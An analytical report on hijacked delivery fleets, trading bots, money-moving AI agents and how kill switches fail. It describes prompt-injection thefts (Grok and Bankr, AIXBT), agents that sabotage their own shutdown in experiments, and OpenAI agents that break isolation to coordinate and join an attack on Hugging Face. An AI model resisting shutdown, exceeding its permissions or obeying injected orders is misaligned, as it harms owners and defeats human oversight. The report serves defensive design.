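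A delivery fleet's permits and public familiarity are harder to buy than drones, but they mostly help an attacker while the drones behave normally. Once several drones leave their routes, the operator can see that something is wrong, whereas nobody may be tracking a drone the attacker bought.

The ability to attack from a distance is probably a bigger advantage. Somebody has to bring a purchased drone close to where it will fly, but a delivery fleet is already in place, and the hijacker can be in another country. French investigators traced part of the fridge attack to internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua.

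The attack also shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible. Two pro-Russian groups claimed the attacks on European fridges on 4 November, though nobody had proved their involvement, according to *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026). Five days later France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Paris prosecutor's published evidence included the use of Farsi and the internet addresses. An impostor could fake both, although the French agencies may well have stronger evidence that they haven't released. Iran had not commented by 10 November. The public had no official culprit for four weeks, and France is now seeking European sanctions based on evidence that outsiders can only partly assess.

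But a hijacker first has to find a way in, which may take months, or very little time if the owner has left a weak password in place. The hijacker may also lose access after one use, because the operator can shut down the backend and repair the flaw. The machines still have their owner's limits on weight and range, and the attacker may be unable to switch off their collision avoidance. For violence against one place, a hijacked delivery fleet therefore seems to offer little that a bought drone doesn't. It would be more useful to someone far away who wanted to disrupt many places at once and didn't need precise control over any of them.

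## Trading bots and agents that move money

An attacker on another continent can hijack a trading program and do all the damage within minutes, often using only a valid credential.

The damage can take three forms. A thief can empty the owner's account. A program can place many unwanted orders and lose money on them. Many programs can also react to the same event at once and move prices for everyone. Theft usually costs the owner no more than the account holds, but runaway orders can cost far more if the program trades on credit.

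### Thefts from AI agents

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 it sent 55.5 ether, then worth a little over $100,000, to an attacker. The money came from what the agent's team called a simulation wallet, which was used to build model portfolios but held real ether.

Accounts of the theft differ. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggests that the attacker used a series of social media posts to get the agent to pay. AIXBT's pseudonymous operator, 0rxbt, denied that anyone had manipulated the agent and said the attacker had got into its dashboard. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* says the attacker entered the dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts, which could explain both versions.

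If the attacker used a stolen login, the agent followed instructions from its own control panel, and training it to ignore instructions in strangers' posts wouldn't have helped. 0rxbt had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a stolen login is less embarrassing than an agent that strangers can trick with a post. The Block found no detailed technical account at the time.

In May 2026, a theft from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was more clearly a case of prompt injection. It also involved an agent, from the company Bankr, that trades and sends cryptocurrency when people ask it to in posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

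The attacker posted a payment order in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply, and Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. The agent then sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, which the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values at $150,000 to $200,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that the attacker had first sent the wallet a membership token, which may have expanded what the wallet could do. The original post has disappeared, so this account relies on other posts and the public record of the transfer.

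Grok was translating a message, a normal request for a chatbot, and Bankr's agent was acting on a plain-language order, as Bankr had built it to do. An earlier version of the agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr's developer said the protection was missing from the latest rewrite, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026).

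A spending limit or a list of approved recipients, enforced by ordinary code outside the model, could also have blocked the transfer. Bankr already offered account owners some such controls. But it had created this wallet automatically, and the developer said that neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's controlled it, so quite possibly nobody was managing its settings.

The developer said the company had recovered 80 per cent of the funds. The blockchain security company SlowMist also records what seems to be a separate theft from Bankr, in which an attacker exploited the same trust between the two agents to reach 14 users' wallets. SlowMist puts the loss at $440,000. Bankr suspended the affected function and promised to repay its customers.

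### Many accounts at once

Most trading bots connect to an exchange through an API key, a credential that lets a program act on a customer's account. A company that supplies bots may hold keys for thousands of customers, so a thief who breaks into it could take over many accounts at once. In December 2022 one such company, 3Commas, admitted that customers' keys had leaked, after insisting for weeks that customers had entered them on fake websites.

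In November 2026 the exchanges Binance and Deribit removed the keys linked to another outside trading tool, SignalPlus, after Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, warned of a possible security problem. Smith (2026), in *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning*, reported that nobody had confirmed the cause or the damage. Removing the keys presumably also cut off customers whose keys were safe, but the exchanges could do it quickly, without waiting for SignalPlus to find the fault.

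The closest publicly known parallel to a hijacked fleet of trading bots is probably an attack on Binance's customers in March 2018. Thieves spent weeks collecting logins through imitation websites and created an API key on each account they entered. They then used the keys to make the accounts buy Viacoin, a little-traded cryptocurrency that the thieves were selling, all within about two minutes. The buying drove the price up sharply, which disturbed the wider market too.

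The attempted theft failed because Binance's systems detected the unusual trading and automatically stopped withdrawals. The thieves had made their profit on the exchange but couldn't withdraw it, and Binance reversed the trades. Eight years later, suspending withdrawals did not stop a much larger theft.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. They took it from the company's own wallets, not through customers' bots. The case matters for agents that move money because the attackers took over a system that authorized payments automatically, and they used one of the company's AI tools in the process.

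Binance published a first reconstruction of the attack on 3 November. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) traces the preparation back to June, when an engineer on the wallet team installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for managing software, while trying to set up an AI coding assistant. Binance noticed the suspicious activity, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's job and who else worked on the wallets.

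In September a supposed recruiter approached a second engineer on a genuine job platform. The engineer had a video interview and a conversation with someone posing as the chief executive of an invented company, then received a programming exercise. The files contained malware that connected the engineer's computer to a server the attackers controlled.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to reach the working environments of two more engineers. There they found a credential that let its holder start new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start their own program, which they used to reach the service that signs the company's transactions.

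A private key produces the signature that makes a cryptocurrency transfer valid. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published a few hours after the theft, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys. The attackers could submit transactions to the service that used the keys, so they didn't need to steal them.

Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, the attackers transferred 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets. Binance detected the abnormal transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals, but money kept leaving because the attackers could bypass its withdrawal system. They had used a feature of the Ethereum blockchain that lets an account delegate some of its authority to a program running on the blockchain.

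To end the theft, Binance had to revoke the delegations, but it had no procedure ready for doing so. It had also divided signing authority so that no single key controlled a wallet. This normally protects well against theft, but it also meant that no single key could cancel a delegation immediately. The last unauthorized transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56. Binance finished revoking the delegation on one of the wallets 14 minutes later.

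The theft lasted 231 minutes, so losses averaged about $27 million a minute. The pace was uneven, but a rehearsed procedure for revoking delegated authority could have saved a great deal of money.

By Binance's provisional count, about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total, was frozen or intercepted. The company promised to cover customers' losses, but customers temporarily lost access to their money. Binance announced on 26 November that it had restored withdrawals, though maintenance still affected a few networks, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group it links to North Korea, whose government denies involvement.

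How much the AI tool contributed is hard to judge. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, Binance is withholding some technical details so that criminals can't use them in new attacks. The attackers may have planted instructions for the tool, which would be prompt injection, or they may simply have used it as the second engineer could.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new element. The rest of the attack used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in concern about fake interviews, but this reading fits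 the published timeline. The attackers already had a foothold inside Binance when they used the tool, and might have found another way to reach the two engineers.

Segal also pointed out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake has to admit to job hunting in order to report it. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but any company could remove some of the pressure to stay quiet by promising in advance not to punish such reports. Running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, would protect even an employee who suspected nothing.

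### Runaway orders at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release cost Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had attacked the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the sequence of events in a 2013 order.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The company was updating it for a new trading service. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003. That function was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much of the order was filled, and it never retested the function.

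A technician copied the new software to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. When trading opened, orders carrying the flag reached that server, which ran the old function. The function kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because those servers began running the old function too.

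By the time Knight stopped the program, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares that Knight didn't own. Together, these positions were more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account that received the trades. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders.

Knight's error also harmed other investors. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and the price moved by more than 5 per cent, so people who bought or sold those shares that morning got distorted prices. Knight survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

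An intruder who could alter the software on one of a trading firm's servers could presumably cause a similar loss on purpose, and the accident suggests how fast it could grow. Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute while its own engineers, with full access and every reason to hurry, were still looking for the cause. The accident doesn't show how easily an outsider could gain that kind of access.

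### Programs that react to the same false news

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. Within about three minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1 per cent, which took about $136 billion off their combined market value. The Associated Press quickly denied the report, and the index recovered within minutes.

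Many observers blamed trading programs, because the fall began too quickly for most people to have read the tweet and decided to sell. Some programs scan news and social media for alarming words. Others don't use news, but sell or withdraw their offers to buy when prices drop suddenly. No public breakdown shows how much of the selling came from each kind, or from people.

The hackers hijacked one Twitter account but didn't hijack any trading programs. The programs belonged to competing firms with separate servers and credentials, and may have worked as their owners intended. They could still fail together because they relied on the same news source, or on prices that others had moved in response to it. Dividing a fleet into cells wouldn't prevent this kind of failure if every cell relied on the same false report.

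The lasting harm was smaller than $136 billion, because anyone who held their shares through the afternoon lost nothing. Those who sold at the bottom, perhaps through automatic orders to sell below a certain price, did lose money. The buyers in those trades gained, so an attacker who had prepared for the fall could have profited.

Newer agents may make this problem worse. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned that many firms could end up relying on the same few AI models and making similar decisions. That is plausible, though a better model might recognise that a report is unconfirmed and wait before trading. There seems to be no public case of AI agents based on language models moving a major market together.

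### Limits, kill functions and halts

Regulated markets use three kinds of protection. Each order is checked against limits before it reaches the exchange. A kill function cancels all of a firm's open orders at once. A halt stops trading in one share or across the whole market.

| Protection | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Brokers must apply them | Firms that trade by algorithm must apply them |
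| Kill function | Exchanges offer it, but the main rule doesn't name it | Firms that trade by algorithm must have one |
| Halt in one share | Usually five minutes | Each exchange sets its own thresholds |
| Market-wide halt | Begins when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day | No single EU-wide trigger |

The American limits come from the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010. A broker that gives customers access to an exchange must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so that customers can't switch them off. In Europe, MiFID II, a financial markets law that has applied since 2018, requires limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on the number of messages a program sends. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time and be able to cancel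 all their open orders immediately.

Pre-trade limits are the fastest protection because nobody has to notice the problem first, but how well they work depends on how the firm sets them. The American rule requiring them was already in force when Knight's trading program went out of control, and the SEC fined the company $12 million for breaking it.

An error at Citigroup shows that trading limits can stop part of a mistaken order and still let some through. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a long list of warnings without reading it all. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices across Europe fell briefly, and British regulators fined the bank nearly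 £62 million.

A kill function is slower, because a person usually has to decide to use it, and it can't undo completed trades. Knight's main problem was the shares it had already bought and sold, and the program kept trading while staff spent much of the 45 minutes trying to repair it. Exchanges canceled some of Knight's trades, but only in six stocks whose prices had moved especially far.

Trading halts protect other people when a firm fails to stop its own trading. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. It set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Researchers still argue about how much this program contributed to the crash that followed, but the effect of the halt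 is fairly clear. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Many individual shares kept falling after that pause, because the stock exchanges had no similar pause for most of them. Regulators responded by giving every major American share a moving price band. For large companies the band usually extends 5 per cent above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses on every exchange. Falls of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 normally halt the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes it for the day.

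Halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds, so halts in those shares left traders unsure what the fund was worth. Small disturbances do not trigger a market-wide halt; the fall after the false tweet, for example, was about a seventh of the size needed.

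These protections check for orders that are too large or prices that move too far, and a careful hijacker can stay within both limits. In Japan, criminals used stolen logins to buy and sell more than ¥500 billion of shares through other people's brokerage accounts in the first five months of 2025, according to the country's financial regulator. The amount stolen was presumably much smaller than the value of the trades. Still, the market was heavily regulated, and many of the orders must have looked normal enough to pass.

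AI agents make it harder for a broker to tell what the customer wanted. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, told them to watch for agents that act beyond the authority their users meant to give, according to Fortune (2026). The report was FINRA's first to include a section on generative AI.

### Why crypto venues offer less protection

A program that trades American shares generally has to go through a broker with a legal duty to check its orders. Crypto exchanges usually let customers connect their programs directly. The exchange may set its own limits, but there is often no company in between that a regulator could hold responsible for failing to check orders.

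Mistakes are also harder to reverse on a blockchain than in the stock market. An American share trade normally settles on the next business day, which leaves some time to find an error, and exchanges have rules for cancelling trades at obviously wrong prices. A blockchain transfer can become final within minutes or seconds. Binance could reverse the trades of March 2018 because they had happened entirely in its own records. In October 2026 the money went to wallets it didn't control, and recovery depended on whether other companies could and would freeze the funds.

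Crypto exchanges do not have to halt together. They trade around the clock in many countries, and if one stops, its customers cannot respond while prices keep moving elsewhere. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, Bitcoin fell by more than 10 per cent and no general halt followed. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. When the price falls too far, an exchange's software automatically sells these traders' holdings, which can push the price down enough to force more sales. These forced closures wiped out a record $19 billion of positions in a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

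Some Binance users had technical faults and saw inconsistent prices during the crash, and the company later offered about $600 million in compensation. Zhao said it was far-fetched to blame Binance for the crash. The crash happened without any hijacking, but an attacker who made enough programs sell could set off the same chain of forced sales. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many programs that would take.

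European law has narrowed the gap somewhat. The EU's regulation on crypto markets (MiCA) requires trading platforms to be able to reject clearly mistaken orders and orders beyond preset limits on price and volume. But MiCA has no equivalent of the MiFID II rule that trading firms must have a kill function. A customer's program may also be trading on a platform outside the EU.

Crypto exchanges have begun to give AI agents direct access. In August 2026 Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* notes that the service has no built-in limit on losses, though customers can set limits through subaccounts, and it reports no losses so far. A subaccount can limit the damage from a hijacking. If it holds $500, and the agent can neither borrow nor reach the main account, the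 customer can lose at most $500 through it. But customers have to set up the subaccount themselves, and many probably won't.

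## How kill switches fail and how they are abused

A kill switch is a way to halt a system or fleet quickly, whatever it is doing. It can fail in two opposite ways. In a blocked stop, someone orders or needs a halt but it doesn't take effect. In a false stop, the system halts without good cause, or on the orders of someone with no right to stop it. A hijacker may want either failure. A thief emptying accounts wants the stop to fail, while someone trying to jam a city's streets with robotaxis may only need to trigger it.

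Discouraging misuse of a stop button tends to make people less likely to press it in an emergency, and vice versa, even on an escalator. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) describes how Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalators' emergency stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. At a station near Boston in February 2026, people walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The local transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

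How easy a kill switch should be to use depends on how much harm a false stop would do compared with a late or missed one. The English train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. That delay is probably worth accepting for an alarm that any frightened passenger can reach. It would be much harder to justify giving the public a switch that stops every robotaxi in a city, since one prank could strand thousands of people. But if the company protects the switch with passwords, approvals and a short list of authorised staff, a real emergency may be over before anyone can use it.

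### The steps of a stop

Stopping a hijacked fleet takes seven steps. A person or sensor has to notice the danger, someone has to decide on a stop, and the person who orders it needs the authority to do so. The order then has to reach the machines, which have to obey it, get to a safe state and stay there. If each step worked 95 per cent of the time and failed independently of the others, the whole stop would work only about 70 per cent of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Real failures aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a stop can fail even when the button itself is reliable.

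Perez collects failures at most of these points. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms correctly warned the control room of high pressure, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with water collecting in the pipes and didn't notice the danger. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

People also carry on after noticing a danger. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, such as when the plane is coming in too fast, but pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Most of the other landings presumably end well, which makes the rule easier to ignore next time. Fleet operators face a similar temptation, because stopping costs money immediately and the trouble may pass. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests from its cars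 surged.

The authority to shut a system down can be too narrow or too loose. In California's oil refineries, any worker may recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This guards against rash shutdowns, though a worker who sees a leak may lose time finding the operator. At the other extreme, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges after a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told it to.

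An order may also fail to arrive, as when a San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo. Railways deal with this danger by stopping first. Laura Sear, who writes for the trade publication PolicyTracker, argues that when the emergency radio link between drivers and signallers is in doubt, a railway's only responsible choice is to limit or stop its services. On 23 June 2026 a failure of the digital railway radio halted trains across Germany for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). Stopping first keeps trains from running when a stop order might not reach them, but it can also halt them unnecessarily.

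Attackers have also targeted the equipment that carries out a stop order. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, the computers that shut the plant down when a reading crosses a dangerous threshold. This could have left the plant unprotected in an emergency. Staff learned of the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

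Stopping a vehicle can be dangerous for the people inside. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as its designers intended, but nobody told the passengers that. Passengers in the robotaxis that halted in live traffic lanes in Wuhan faced a similar choice between staying inside and getting out into the road.

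Finally, a stopped machine can start again. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes weren't strong enough to hold it alone, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which was right for the fire but cut the air supply to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. A fleet operator could make the same kind of mistake by switching off a server that was sending the vehicles the command to stay parked.

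### The Polish railway stops of August 2023

Polish trains carry radios that apply the brakes automatically when they receive an emergency signal called radio-stop. The signal stops every train in the area that receives it, so a driver or signaller who sees an obstruction doesn't have to call each one. In August 2023 the signal had no encryption and no check on who was sending it.

On the night of Friday 25 August, unauthorised signals stopped trains around Szczecin, in north-west Poland. Gizmodo's *Poland’s Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack* reports that 20 freight and passenger trains were stopped. According to Notes from Poland (2023), the track operator reported delays to more than 20 services. Between the signals, the sender broadcast the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Trains were running again within hours. When another signal reached a freight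 train in the region on Saturday evening, staff checked that there was no danger and the traffic controller let the driver continue.

On Sunday the stops spread to the area around Białystok, in the north-east. Radio Kielce reported that five trains halted in the morning and set off again after a few minutes, and that five more halted around noon. At about 1 p.m. police arrested a 29-year-old police officer and a 24-year-old man in a Białystok flat.

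Unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions on the Tuesday after the arrests, according to Reuters (2023). In April 2025, Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW, 2025) announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year.

The known harm in August 2023 was delay, and the track company said passengers had been in no danger. That may be true of a train halted in open country for a few minutes, but ABW said the Wrocław stops had risked a large-scale disaster. The danger of a stop signal depends on where the trains are when they receive it, and the sender may not know where all of them are.

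People first suspected Russia because Poland was a main route for supplies to Ukraine. Paweł Szefernaker, a deputy interior minister, called the stops an attempt to destabilise the country before October's elections. The security news site Niebezpiecznik thought a prank was more likely, and objected to the word "cyberattack" because the senders hadn't broken into anything. The anthem is weak evidence for either view, since a prankster or a Russian agent could easily have played it.

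Prosecutors charged the two men with creating a sense of threat and causing imminent danger to land traffic, which together carry up to eight years in prison. Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reports that a court ordered both men detained for three months and that the police dismissed the officer. The charges concerned Sunday's stops, so they don't settle who caused the larger disruption around Szczecin. Ground News' *The Trial over Illegal Train Stops Has Concluded*, which summarises a Polish press report, says the men faced sentences of three and a half years and a year and a half. Prosecutors presumably requested those terms, because the court had not yet given its verdict.

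Poland's state audit office blamed the infrastructure minister for poor crisis planning, not for the open stop signal. Iwona Zubrzycka-Wasil reports in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* that the minister's crisis plan identified risks on the roads but none on the railways. The auditors found the railway companies' own procedures adequate. Their review covered unauthorised stop signals from 2020 onwards, so the railway had at least three years' warning.

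The signal probably went without an identity check for several reasons. A check could have blocked a genuine warning, for instance from a radio with an expired key. Adding one would also have meant changing the equipment on many companies' locomotives when Poland was already planning to replace the whole radio system. *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego* (Pawlik, 2018), a presentation for Poland's Railway Institute, proposed switching off the old radio in 2023 or 2024. On that timetable, the stops began shortly before the weakness would have disappeared.

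The replacement, a digital radio system called GSM-R, entered full service on the first Polish lines only in December 2025. It was due to cover about 1,500 kilometres by March 2026, according to *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), a press release from the track company PKP PLK. That is less than a tenth of the national network. netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* (2026) reported that in October the company finished testing the system on the Central Railway Line, a main north–south route. PKP PLK expects far fewer unauthorised alarms on the new system.

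But an emergency call on the new system doesn't apply the brakes. The driver has to hear it and act, which reduces false stops but adds a step at which a real stop can fail. Pawlik explains that the European designers of GSM-R considered automatic braking across an area and rejected it because it could leave trains stopped in tunnels or on bridges, badly disrupted traffic, and would have required rebuilding locomotives and getting them approved again.

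Polish drivers and the country's rail accident investigators wanted to keep automatic braking. Pawlik proposed a compromise that would track each train's position and let the driver decide in places where braking was dangerous. This seems better than choosing between the two errors, because it reduces the damage from false stops while keeping automatic braking on most of the line. PKP PLK's announcement mentions no such system.

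### A switch in the manufacturer's hands

An identity check protects against strangers, but not against the company that built the machine. A manufacturer that can replace a vehicle's software remotely may also be able to disable the vehicle. The manufacturer's government might order it to do so, or an intruder might use its access.

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, examined this risk in 2025 by testing two electric buses inside a mountain, where it could isolate them from outside networks. One was a new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, so nobody could use them to get into it.

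Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that the manufacturer Yutong could, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics, and that a mobile connection led to the system controlling the battery and power supply. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, which the platform's provider has since fixed. The cameras had no internet connection, so nobody could use them to watch passengers remotely.

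News reports made the finding sound more certain. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) opened by saying the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. The story soon spread to Denmark and the United Kingdom, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the unit handling data connections has no physical link to steering, propulsion or brakes. Yutong added that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, displays and diagnostics.

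Yutong and Ruter disagree more about power than about steering and brakes. Ruter claimed that there was a route to the battery and power supply, but not that anyone could drive the bus from China. Cutting the power would stop the bus regardless of what its steering is connected to. Yutong denies that the data unit is connected to propulsion, which is hard to reconcile with Ruter's claim. The two public statements don't resolve the question, but an independent engineer with access to the bus probably could.

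Much of this threat remains hypothetical. Ruter doesn't describe anyone stopping a bus over the mobile network. It is unclear whether a disabled bus would lose power in traffic or fail to start the next morning, which would be much less dangerous. There is no public evidence that Yutong has planned to disable buses or that the Chinese government has asked it to. A manufacturer that disabled one city's buses would lose customers everywhere, so the threat is most plausible in a war or a severe crisis, when a government might accept that loss.

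Manufacturers elsewhere have been accused of using such a switch for commercial reasons. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes Polish trains that refused to run after a competitor of the manufacturer had serviced them. The repair company hired hackers, who found software that appeared to immobilise a train in certain conditions, such as after it had spent more than ten days at a competing workshop. The manufacturer has denied sabotaging the trains.

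Governments can also cut off a product through its supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it was worried about a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July. A company whose agents ran only on those models would have lost its agents for almost three weeks, wherever it was based.

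Ruter responded by building firewalls and delaying signals to the buses so that it could inspect updates before they arrived. The Yutong bus is fairly easy to isolate because it has only one outside connection, but Ruter expects newer, more integrated buses to be harder. The delay also holds up urgent repairs. DJI's fix for its vacuum cleaners worked so quickly because the company had direct access to its servers. Sustainable Bus points out that the risk comes from remote updates, which the new Mercedes eIntouro also receives. The manufacturer's nationality mainly affects which government could put pressure on it.

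### Why AI agents are the hardest to stop

Perez distinguishes four types of stop, based on an escalator, a process plant, a railway and AI agents.

| Type | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone nearby | People don't press the button, or press it for fun |
| Process plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | An abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a toxic release |
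| Railway | Drivers and controllers, often after a passenger's alarm | Halting one train affects the trains around it |
| AI agents | Developers, users' companies and infrastructure operators, each for one part | Activity can continue elsewhere, and the agent may resist |

Most fleets combine several of these difficulties. A single delivery robot is much like the escalator, because a passer-by could safely press a stop button on it. Robotaxis are more like a railway, since they share the road with one another and with everyone else. AI agents that trade or place orders can have all of the difficulties.

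An agent seems easy to stop. Perez points out that an ordinary program carries out the model's decisions, and that people can halt this program whatever the model outputs, using conventional means such as cancelling a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

An agent's work rarely stays in one program. Suppose a warehouse's purchasing agent has placed orders with three suppliers, scheduled a payment at a bank and asked a haulier's agent to arrange delivery. Switching off the model prevents new decisions, but the orders, payment and delivery request remain active. The warehouse can cancel its own agent's credential, but it can't switch off the haulier's agent. In the Binance theft, transfers likewise continued after the exchange moved to suspend withdrawals.

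Stopping a system partway through a task can also cause damage, as it can at a chemical plant. If a trading agent buys one asset and is due to sell another to balance the risk, halting it between the two orders leaves its owner with the unbalanced risk. Someone has to decide in advance which tasks the agent should finish, which it should cancel and in what order.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the people who can see the harm may be unable to stop its source. Later investigations found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the test, not the single agent described in early accounts. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems but couldn't ask for the agents to be shut down, because it didn't know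 where the attack came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents four days later.

A stop order is less likely to stop every agent in a larger fleet. If the order has a 99.5 per cent chance of working on each of 1,000 independent agents, five will keep running on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is below 1 per cent. Five stray robotaxis are manageable, but five software agents with valid credentials could keep moving money and, if they have permission to start new agents, could replace the ones that stopped.

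Agents may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those situations were artificial. In more realistic tests, resisting shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent. Neither figure measures how often this would happen in a commercial fleet, but both are high enough that a stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Cancelling an agent's credentials cuts off its access even if it ignores an instruction to shut down.

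More often, the stop may come too late. An agent might sell its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Or it might drift away from its task through a series of small, reasonable-looking steps, none of which would justify stopping it. Perez also imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Switching off the agent would not restart the plants, which could take days to recover, and people would have no other drinking water in the meantime.

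## Designing a stop that an attacker can neither block nor trigger

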